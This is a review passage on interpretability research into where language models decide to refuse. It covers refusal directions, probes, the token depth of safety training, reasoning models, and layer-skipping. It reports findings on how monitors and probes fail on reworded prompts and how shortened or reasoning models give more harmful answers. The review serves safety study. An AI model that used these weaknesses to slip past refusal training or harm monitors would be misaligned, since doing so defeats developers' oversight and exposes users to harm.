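The experimenters built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, one asks for something unsafe, and the other two are answerable versions of these. They kept a set only if all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the others. The six were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original form and after extra training in refusal.

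Son and colleagues subtracted the hidden states of the answerable prompts from those of the refused ones and averaged the differences for each kind of refusal. This gave two directions at each layer. Their cosine similarity rose through the early layers and peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between 25% and 50% of the way through the layers.

They also report that the component common to both directions has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 would mean complete overlap. This is the same finding in another form. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the projection onto the line midway between them always has length

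$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

which is 0.92 for $c = 0.70$ and 0.95 for $c = 0.79$.

To find where the two kinds of refusal diverge, Son and colleagues took the part of the final layer's knowledge direction that the two kinds don't share, and measured how far each kind moved along it at every layer. Both stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply at the end. Reference directions from other layers gave similar results. But the measure isn't corrected for the size of the hidden states, which usually grows with depth, so some of the late separation may reflect size alone.

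Safety refusals and knowledge refusals also seem to differ much earlier. A probe trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with an accuracy of 80% to 86%, while one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. This gap was present from the early layers onward. The reason for a refusal may therefore be partly readable in the early layers, even if it doesn't affect the wording until the last ones.

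The experiments also don't establish that the models "commit" to refusing at the layer of greatest similarity. Adding either direction at that layer made the models refuse answerable prompts more often, strongly in the retrained Llama and only slightly in the retrained Gemma, so the shared direction can promote refusal. Showing commitment would also require evidence that changes in later layers can't easily reverse the outcome.

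### Whether the late layers only phrase the refusal

Supporters of the early-classifier view can accept most of these findings and reply that the late layers only put into words a decision already made. On this view, "Sorry" becomes the leading prediction at layer 22 of Qwen2.5 because the model has to produce a word at some point, and Gemma's apology features at layer 31 would also help word the refusal. The sequence Son and colleagues describe fits this reply well, with the shared part of refusal in the first half of the network and the stated reason in the last layers.

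The reply is less convincing for a classifier that finishes within the first fifth of the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing harmful content still reduced the refusal signal at layer 14, or 44% of the depth, and in OLMo it did so at layer 16. With features switched off at layer 20, Gemma neither refused nor deflected five of 20 harmful prompts, so more than the phrasing had changed. A head at layer 6 may predict these refusals well because harm and refusal usually coincide, even though the model has not yet turned its recognition of harm into a refusal. If so, the head should fail mainly on the harmful prompts that the model answers and the harmless ones that it refuses, which are the exceptions that Zhao and colleagues used.

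Even the reversals at layers 20 and 21 don't show whether late layers determine the decision to refuse or only its wording. The two are hard to separate in a language model, because a layer that only supplies the opening words can still determine the rest of the answer. When Li and Harris skipped layer 21, the answer began "Here is a fake news report". Layer 21 may have contained part of the decision. Or the earlier layers may have already produced a decision to refuse that, without layer 21, didn't affect the first few words, after which the report was the most natural continuation.

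## The view that refusal is settled over several words, not in one pass

On the fourth view, a model settles on a refusal over several words, and each new word can strengthen or weaken it. The first three views place the decision at different depths in the network, but all assume that it is complete before the model writes the first word of its answer. If the fourth view is right, a hidden state from before the first word may not reliably predict whether the model will refuse, even if it comes from a deep layer.

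### Depth in tokens and depth in layers

Researchers use "depth" in two senses that are easy to confuse, and a refusal can be shallow in one and deep in the other. Depth in layers is how many layers the model has applied to a given token. Depth in tokens is how many tokens of its answer the model has written.

The results of a model's last layers can reach the first layers of the next pass only through the chosen word, because attention at layer 5, for example, can't use what the model computed for earlier tokens at layer 30. Once a model has written "I cannot", even its earliest layers can use the fact that a refusal has begun. In a 32-layer model, a refusal settled over five tokens can therefore depend on a chain of up to 160 layer computations, although each token passes through only 32 layers.

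### What safety training changes

The best-known evidence on depth in tokens comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the next-word predictions of a chat model and its base model at each position $k$ in the answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

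Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how the models begin their answers.

Base models will often complete a refusal if given its first few words. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only has to teach them to start one.

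Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to produce harmful text, so it is rarely penalized for doing so. But the team then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, often placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. After this training, the model's predictions differed from the base model's at later positions too, and it became much more likely to break off a harmful answer.

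In later work, a staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm becomes easier to read from the hidden states as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal was clear only at inserted tokens of the kind that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the words of the answer.

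None of this shows how many layers a refusal needs, since choosing the first word may take all of them. It doesn't clearly favour the fourth view either. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", which suggests that the outcome is nearly certain from the start. But both openings start with "I", which is ambiguous, so the refusal isn't visible in the text until the second word.

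### A signal that must be present at every word

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studies Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small feed-forward networks (here 128) and send each token through only a few of them.

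The model refuses some harmful requests in English but answers them in other languages, although its middle layers represent harm in nearly the same way in all six languages tested. To test whether this representation could produce a refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts to the hidden state at layer 10. They then used the logit lens to measure how the log-probability of a refusal word changed within a single pass.

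| Layer | Change in the log-probability of a refusal word |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

At layer 10, the added signal made the refusal word about 5.5 times as probable, but at the output it made the word less probable. Kompella and Mahajan describe the effect as fading within about two layers. Their figures show a slower decline, with almost the full effect still present at layer 12.

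When Kompella and Mahajan added the same signal at layer 10 for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of the harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals in only about 13% of the harmful cases. They conclude that the model builds up a refusal as it generates text, rather than deriving it from its detection of harm in one pass.

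The two experiments aren't fully comparable, because one measures the probability of a word and the other measures whole answers. Even without the signal, the refusal word's log-probability at the output was about −38, so its probability was practically zero. A model that is about to start reasoning is unlikely to write "sorry" next, so the single-pass test may have measured refusal at a point where none could appear. A better comparison would add the signal in the first pass only and let the model write its whole answer.

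The layer at which the signal was added still mattered when the signal was present throughout. In a separate series of tests, adding it at layer 8 produced refusals in 93% of cases, falling to 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Even if a refusal builds up over many words, information about harm seems to be needed by about the middle layer in each pass. Kompella and Mahajan limit their claim about generation to Sarvam-30B because the second model they examined doesn't write out its reasoning and they didn't repeat this test on it.

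### Reasoning models

The first pass is least likely to settle the outcome in reasoning models, because their first word begins a chain of reasoning and is neither a refusal nor an answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning. At the last layer of a 32-layer model, "Okay" had a probability of 55% and "Alright" 45%. The late layers favoured these words both when the model went on to give a harmful answer and when it eventually refused, so anyone who looked only at the first word would conclude that the model was about to comply in both cases.

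The team also measured how strongly the hidden states pointed in directions associated with refusal. At the first generated token, this signal dropped sharply in the distilled models but stayed strong in chat models from the same families. The gap widened in all three pairs, by between 20% and 189% on a normalised scale. The Llama-based distilled model showed a similar drop on harmless requests, so some of the drop may reflect the switch to reasoning. However, the first word does affect the result. When the team made the models begin their reasoning with "Safety", the share of harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a Qwen-based one.

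Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, also found a weak point, but at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer and applied it to every token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, held steady through most of the reasoning and then dropped steeply at the last few tokens before the answer. The drop was larger in deeper layers. The better-aligned Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. The two findings are compatible if the signal is weak when the reasoning starts, recovers as it continues and falls again at the end. A probe that reads a single token could then give opposite results depending on which token it reads.

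*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tests whether a model's reasoning influences whether it refuses. The researchers had four models write five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each chain. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table shows the average standard deviation of these scores, first across all answers to a prompt and then across answers that share the same reasoning.

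| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this decrease would occur even if the reasoning had no influence. If one answer in 25 complied by chance, the standard deviation would be 0.20 over all 25 answers but would average only 0.08 over the five groups, because four of the groups would contain no variation. This effect could explain part of the decrease in the first three models, but not the fifteenfold decrease in gpt-oss-20b. The influence of the reasoning is also clear in individual prompts. For one prompt, the Llama-based model always refused after three of the chains of reasoning and always complied after the other two.

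Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested when the outcome becomes fixed, using the 32 prompts per model for which the reasoning mattered most. They kept the first part of a chain, let the model write the rest ten times and checked how much the results varied. In the Llama-based model, the first few sentences usually fixed the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The difference may come from training, since OpenAI taught gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety rules, while the distilled Llama-based model learned to imitate another model's text. But the two models also differ in size.

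*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in the same Llama-based model depends on both its written reasoning and its hidden states. Altering either one alone reversed fewer than half of the model's refusals, while altering both reversed nearly all. The paper also found that a search for stock phrases caught only 36% of this model's refusals, so experiments on reasoning models need a better way to label refusals. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), probes on the unfinished reasoning of the model s1.1-7B predicted whether the final answer would be safe, though the results depended on how much reasoning the probes had seen and how far ahead they had to predict.

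### Training the decision to come first

Developers can also train a reasoning model to decide earlier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, started from the observation that the distilled DeepSeek models refuse harmful requests well when their reasoning is switched off. They trained a small separate classifier on the refusals of a safe model, such as the same model without reasoning, and used it to assign each prompt a probability of refusal. During further training, a linear head had to predict this probability from the reasoning model's last-layer hidden states for the prompt, before any reasoning. The training minimised

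$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ rewards refusing harmful requests directly and reasoning normally about harmless ones, $L_{\text{align}}$ is the head's prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The team discarded the head after training.

Across six models, the share of harmful requests not refused fell from 26–67% to 2.9–7.1% on the StrongREJECT benchmark, and from 51–64% to 14–25% on a harder set of disguised requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose in four of the models, with the largest increase in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based DeepSeek model (from 4.0% to 11.4%). They fell in the other two, from 16.8% to 10.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.8% to 10.8% in Qwen3-8B.

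Ordinary training on refusals explains much of the improvement on the easier benchmark. Before training, that same 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 66.0% of the StrongREJECT requests. After training, it failed to refuse 11.2% without the head's contribution and 5.4% with it. The head made a larger difference on the disguised requests, reducing failures from 53.6% to 18.8%. Where a model settles a refusal therefore depends partly on how its developers train it. A refusal settled at an early token also need not be settled in an early layer. The training changed the deeper layers most, perhaps because the head took its input from the last layer.

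### When the answer is neither a refusal nor full compliance

All these experiments assume that an answer either refuses or complies. OpenAI moved away from that division with GPT-5, using a method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

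$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ earns nothing. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, while a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ earns 0.6. The reward depends on what the answer contains, so the model has no reason to divide requests into two groups.

This makes a yes-or-no target less suitable for a shortened network. When a user asked for technical details about igniting fireworks, GPT-5 began with "Sorry" and withheld the figures, but then recommended safety standards and offered a checklist for suppliers. People could disagree about whether to label this a refusal or a partial answer. The safety of such an answer can also depend on how specific its tenth sentence is, which may not be predictable from the hidden state before the first word. A short classifier might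 instead predict which of the three kinds of answer the model will give, or how much detail it will include.

The change seems to have made the models more useful without making them less safe. In a controlled comparison of two otherwise similar models, human reviewers rated 90% of the answers safe after the new training and 87% after refusal training. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by contrast, keeps the boundary between refusing and answering but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

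### What the first pass predicts in older chat models

Defenders of the first three views can reply that most of this evidence concerns unusual or recent models, and the two sides have indeed mostly tested different models. A chat model that doesn't reason first has to start its answer at once, and Yamaguchi and colleagues themselves say that it must decide before its first response token. For short, direct requests, the prediction is very good. Howard and colleagues reached an AUC of at least 0.992 in seven models, using only the last token of the prompt.

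| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| **Predicting refusal from the first pass** | |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 7B, Granite 3.1 8B |
| Howard and colleagues | Seven models of up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| **Following refusal through the generated text** | |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Two distilled DeepSeek models, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b |
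| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Three distilled DeepSeek models, compared with matching chat models |

Both sides could therefore be right about the models they studied. But predicting a refusal accurately from the prompt doesn't prove that the decision is already complete. At temperature 0, which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used, the prompt determines the whole answer, so a good enough classifier could predict the refusal even if it was settled only at the tenth word. Consistent outcomes don't prove it either, because a decision made during reasoning may come out the same every time. To find out whether ordinary chat models settle a refusal while processing the prompt or while generating the answer, an experimenter has to change the computation in each phase separately, for example by restoring missing layers in only one of them.

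## Whether a short classifier captures the model's decision or only the prompt's topic

A classifier that reads the first fifth of a network's layers could predict most refusals without detecting the model's decision to refuse. It may have learned to recognise words and phrasing that harmful prompts tend to share. It may also recognise harm itself, which usually leads to a refusal. The claim that the classifier captures the model's decision needs evidence that neither kind of recognition explains its success.

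### Testing on another dataset

A head that has learned features specific to one dataset should do worse on another. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore trained heads on their AdvBench prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, then did the reverse. Heads that used the full network did about as well on the new dataset, but heads that used fewer layers lost more performance. For Gemma 7B, the heads reached an F1 score of 0.9 on AdvBench with six of the model's 28 layers, about 20% of its depth. The same kind of head needed 14 layers, about 50%, to do so on OR-Bench. On adversarially altered prompts, agreement with the full models also became stable only from about half the network's depth onward.

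Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. AdvBench consists of instructions, while OR-Bench also contains questions, so a shallow head may have learned patterns that occur only in instructions. They treat the test on a second dataset as a better lower bound on the size of the safety classifier. For Gemma, this would put the end of the classifier at about the middle of the network instead of in the first fifth, which would nearly agree with the view that refusal is concentrated in the middle layers.

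But poor transfer doesn't prove that the decision is missing at 20%. Layer 6 might contain both the decision and an accidental pattern that predicts it equally well on AdvBench. The head may learn the pattern instead, and then it fails on OR-Bench even though the decision was available. Training a head on both datasets and testing it on a third would make this less likely.

### Word counts and base models

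Text-only classifiers, which Kazei used for refusals over unknown facts, also do well on harmful prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated harmful from harmless prompts with naive Bayes, which compares how often words and short phrases occur in each class. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Probes on the models' hidden states exceeded 98%, but on many of these datasets they could improve on naive Bayes by only a few percentage points.

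The probes were far less accurate on data unlike their training prompts. The table gives their accuracy at the first, middle and last layers, both on the kind of prompts used in training and on harmful prompts from AdvBench.

| Model | Familiar data: first, middle, last layer | AdvBench: first, middle, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2%, 99.7%, 99.6% | 24.0%, 38.4%, 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9%, 99.6%, 99.5% | 23.3%, 31.7%, 41.7% |
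| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1%, 99.9%, 99.6% | 32.5%, 46.0%, 43.4% |

On data like the classifier's training data, accuracy is almost at its ceiling after one layer, so a curve of accuracy against depth is nearly flat and reveals little about where the model computes anything. Classifiers using deeper layers transferred somewhat better to unfamiliar data, but even they missed more than half of the AdvBench prompts.

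Some of this collapse may come from the threshold. If every AdvBench prompt scores lower than the training prompts did, a probe can miss most of them and still rank them above harmless ones. But the threshold doesn't explain the worst cases. After training on a different harmful dataset, the probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.2% of the AdvBench prompts but 10.2% of the harmless instructions in another unfamiliar dataset.

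Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, but only 4% after GPT-4o reworded them. The probe had evidently learned, in large part, the phrasing of requests in harmful datasets.

This is less of a problem for Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, because the harmless half of their AdvBench set consists of rewritten harmful requests. For example, a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities became one for a script to "identify and help fix" them. The two halves therefore match in topic and structure, although a classifier can still use single words such as "exploit" and "fix" to separate them. The matching may be why their deeper heads worked on a new dataset when Wang and colleagues' probes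 did not.

Safety training hardly affected Wang and colleagues' probes, which fits Zhou and colleagues' results on base models. The probes on three base models were 99.2% to 99.6% accurate on familiar data, almost the same as on the chat versions, and failed on AdvBench to a similar extent.

Hidden states contain more information than word counts when the prompts are harder to tell apart. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with the same alarming words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data, then applied probes trained on XSTest to OR-Bench. The table gives the probes' AUC and the median of the layers that worked best in training.

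| Classifier | Typical layer | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | none | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19 of 28 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 41 of 48 | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 44 of 64 | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, the lead shrank to 0.03 for Llama. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. Safety training again made little difference. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the developers' chat versions, the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by −0.006 to +0.027.

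The typical best layers lie between 56% and 85% of the way through these networks, far beyond the first fifth. Distinguishing prompts that share alarming words may therefore take more layers than recognising the words. These depths are rough, because the best layer varied considerably with the training prompts.

### The score of a perfect harm detector

Even a head that passes all these tests and really detects harm may not capture the model's decision. We can use Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' results to calculate how high such a head would score.

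The F1 score reported for each full model measures how well its refusals match the dataset's harm labels. F1 depends only on how many prompts both mark as positive and how many only one does, so it stays the same if the refusals and labels swap roles. A perfect harm detector would therefore get the same score as a predictor of the model's refusals. Together with the number of refusals, this score gives the approximate total number of harmless prompts the model refuses and harmful prompts it answers.

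| Model | Perfect harm detector, AdvBench set | Perfect harm detector, OR-Bench | Model's errors on OR-Bench, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.97 | 0.95 | about 50 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.88 | about 125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.89 | about 120 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.93 | 0.83 | about 210 |

A detector that identified harmful prompts perfectly, but used no information about the model, would have an F1 above 0.8 in all eight cases. The heads that pass 0.8 at a fifth of the depth could therefore be recognising only harm. Real heads don't detect harm perfectly, so a head could score below this detector and still have picked up something about the model's decision. The overall F1 can't show whether a head has learned anything about that decision or only detects harm.

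### Prompts on which the model errs

A better test scores the classifier only on prompts that the full model wrongly refuses or wrongly answers, the kind of prompts Zhao and colleagues used. A classifier that captures the model's decision would repeat these mistakes, whereas a perfect harm detector would disagree with the model on every one of them.

For example, a model tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts might err on 50 of each. One classifier detects harm perfectly. Another copies the model's decisions but gets a random 10% of them wrong. The table shows how often each agrees with the model.

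| What the model does | Prompts | Harm detector agrees | Imperfect copy agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful prompt | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Answers a harmless prompt | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Answers a harmful prompt | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Refuses a harmless prompt | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both classifiers correctly predict 450 of the 500 refusals and predict 50 refusals that don't happen, so each has an F1 of 450/(450 + 50) = 0.90. On the 100 prompts where the model errs, however, the harm detector matches none of the model's decisions, while the copy matches 90.

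Real results would be less clear-cut. A model probably errs most often on borderline prompts, where a good but imperfect classifier would also be least reliable, so the classifier might reproduce well under 90% of the model's errors. The test also needs enough errors. Gemma makes only about 30 on the 1,040 AdvBench prompts. Llama 2 makes plenty on OR-Bench, but nearly all are refusals of harmless prompts, which a classifier that always predicts refusal would match. Refusals of harmless prompts and answers to harmful ones therefore need separate scores.

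Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report a related result in their appendix, though they did not run this test. They tried three more models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr RMU, whose refusals match the harm labels less well (an F1 of 0.62 to 0.77 on OR-Bench). The heads predicted these models' refusals less accurately, and on OR-Bench the scores dropped around the middle of the network. This would be expected if the heads relied partly on harm. But the refusal labels may also be less accurate, since Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that Llama 3's refusals are harder to detect from their wording.

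### Prompts on which models disagree

Even a classifier head that repeats the model's errors may depend only on the prompt's wording. Many models refuse harmless prompts that contain words such as "kill", so a word counter trained on a model's decisions could learn to predict those refusals. Comparing models solves this problem, because if one model refuses a prompt and another answers it, the text alone can't explain the difference.

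Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, built a test on this idea for 15 chat models. For two models A and B, they take only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which a classifier built on A predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. They then calculate

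$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose both classifiers use only the text, in the same way, and this gives A an AUC of 0.7. B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, so the same scores give B an AUC of 0.3, and $\Pi$ is zero. If each classifier perfectly predicted its own model's decisions, $\Pi$ would be 1. Using each model's own probability of starting with a refusal word gave a $\Pi$ of 0.45 to 0.49, which is a more realistic standard than 1 for a classifier that captures the model's decision. Every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts.

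The position in the prompt mattered, as Zhao and colleagues had found. The scores were largely independent of the particular model's decision at the last token of the user's instruction, but followed it at the last token before the answer. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also place their heads at the end of the prompt, so those heads can in principle detect the model's decision.

Mishra and colleagues compare positions in the prompt, and one of their main classifiers, the Latent Guard monitor that Zhao and colleagues designed, averages over every layer. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how early in the network the scores begin to follow the individual model. Calculating $\Pi$ for a head at each successive layer would show this.

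Another of their results shows that a classifier can seem to read a model's decision even when it has no access to the model. They measured how well various scores predicted a model's refusals after accounting for the harm label and for how many of the other models refused the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in the score from Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.9. For Latent Guard, which reads the model's hidden states at the end of the instruction, the factor was about 1.4.

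Text-only classifiers also detected harm well. On reworded prompts, one based on word counts ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models. Linear probes at the end of the instruction did about as well as a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning.

### Classifiers that aim at harm itself

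Some systems use part of a network, or its hidden states, to detect whether a prompt is harmful rather than to predict whether the model will refuse it. Such a detector is most useful on harmful requests that the model would answer, which a classifier that copied the model's decisions would miss.

Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, cut three models after each layer in turn and trained a linear classifier on the output of the remaining layers. They report a weighted F1, which averages the scores for the safe and unsafe classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get about 0.33 on their balanced data.

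| Model | Shallow version | Best version | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5 layers: 0.95 | 12 layers: 0.95 | 24 layers: 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4 layers: 0.94 | 7 layers: 0.96 | 16 layers: 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9 layers: 0.95 | 12 layers: 0.96 | 32 layers: 0.94 |

The best versions use 38% to 50% of the layers, but versions that use only 21% to 28% do nearly as well. This shallower range is close to the depth at which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' heads begin to predict refusals, which makes it more plausible that those heads mainly recognise harm.

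However, the shallow networks are probably worse at recognising harm than their scores suggest. All the safe prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and all the unsafe ones from a safety benchmark, so a classifier could score well by recognising the source. The Qwen-based classifier reached 0.82 after training on only five prompts, which suggests that the sources are easy to tell apart. GPT-4o also scored 0.82, but it was given no examples from the two sources.

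Anthropic has built monitors for a similar purpose without shortening the network. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for less compute-intensive ways to detect requests for information about biological weapons. The main model has to process the prompt anyway, so a monitor that reuses its hidden states adds very little computation. A linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining a copy of the last layer matched a classifier a quarter of the main model's size, and retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. In early tests, probes worked well right up to the last layer, so the information was not confined to a narrow band of layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) extends the approach to the model's answers, with probes that can combine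 several layers.

One version of the probe adds a question at the end of the prompt asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding a request to classify the prompt helped probes work on new datasets for Llama and Gemma models, but less clearly for Qwen. The question may help the probe use what the model can recognise, since Wang and colleagues' three models were right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether prompts were harmful. But the final hidden state then helps produce an answer to the added question, so it is a poor place to look for the decision to refuse the user.

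*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) combines signals of refusal and of harm. At every layer, it measures how far the last token's hidden state points in the refusal direction. It also uses the outputs of non-linear classifiers trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts at various layers and tokens. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, then uses both kinds of signal to decide whether to block the prompt. The longer *AlignTree* preprint (2025) reports 98.86% accuracy on test prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The most influential layers tended to be in the middle of the models, but the system uses all of the layers, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a truncated network would perform.

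A signal for harm can differ greatly from a signal for refusal. Qwen2.5 0.5B helped with 91% of a set of requests for malicious software, so a perfect copy of its refusal decisions would have let the same 91% through. When Goren and colleagues' system used only the refusal direction, the model still helped with 89%, compared with 4% when the system also used the harm classifiers. A model that rarely refuses such requests apparently has little refusal signal, even though its hidden states differ between these requests and ordinary prompts.

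## Whether ordinary models with missing layers still refuse

Experimenters can also have a model with missing layers write its own answers and check whether it still declines harmful requests. Each layer of an ordinary model has its own weights, so leaving out a layer also leaves out whatever only that layer has learned.

The experiments seem to contradict each other. In some, shortened models help with many more harmful requests, and in another they appear to refuse almost everything. Much of the conflict comes from how automatic judges label text that no longer makes sense.

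### Answers that begin from an early layer

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, tested two chat models, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, on harmful requests that the full models refused (169 for Llama and 157 for Vicuna). They produced the start of each answer from an early layer, and three people rated each answer as safe, harmful or uninformative. Both models, especially Vicuna, gave more harmful answers than at full depth. They also gave more uninformative answers, because decoding from an early layer makes the text less fluent.

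The raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.324. Leaving out the uninformative answers raised it only to 0.415, so they also disagreed about which of the other answers were harmful.

A second experiment used 100 subtler requests and an automatic rater. Llama 2 responded to 39% of the requests at full depth and to at most 40% when decoding started from any single earlier layer, but 55% got a response from at least one of the tested layers after layer 13. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that different layers block different requests. They may be right, but the combined rate would exceed the best single rate even if the failures were random, because testing many layers gives each request many chances of a response.

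### Shortened versions of Llama 3 8B

Li and Harris compared the full Llama 3 8B with four shortened versions. Two of these, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, skip different parts of the model depending on the token. FlexiDepth skips whole layers, but only among layers 17 to 32, while DiffSkip skips feed-forward parts. The other two versions have 24 layers each; ShortGPT deletes layers and LaCo merges them. The harmful requests come from WildJailbreak, a test set that includes disguised requests, and a separate model called WildGuard judged the answers.

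| Version | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest questions refused | WildJailbreak answers stuck in repetition | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.33% | 4.4% | 0% | 70.36% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 12.0% | 4.17% | 65.66% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 12.0% | 91.67% | 63.28% |
| ShortGPT | 60.42% | 76.8% | 97.92% | 2.05% |
| LaCo | 41.67% | 46.4% | 88.54% | 2.58% |

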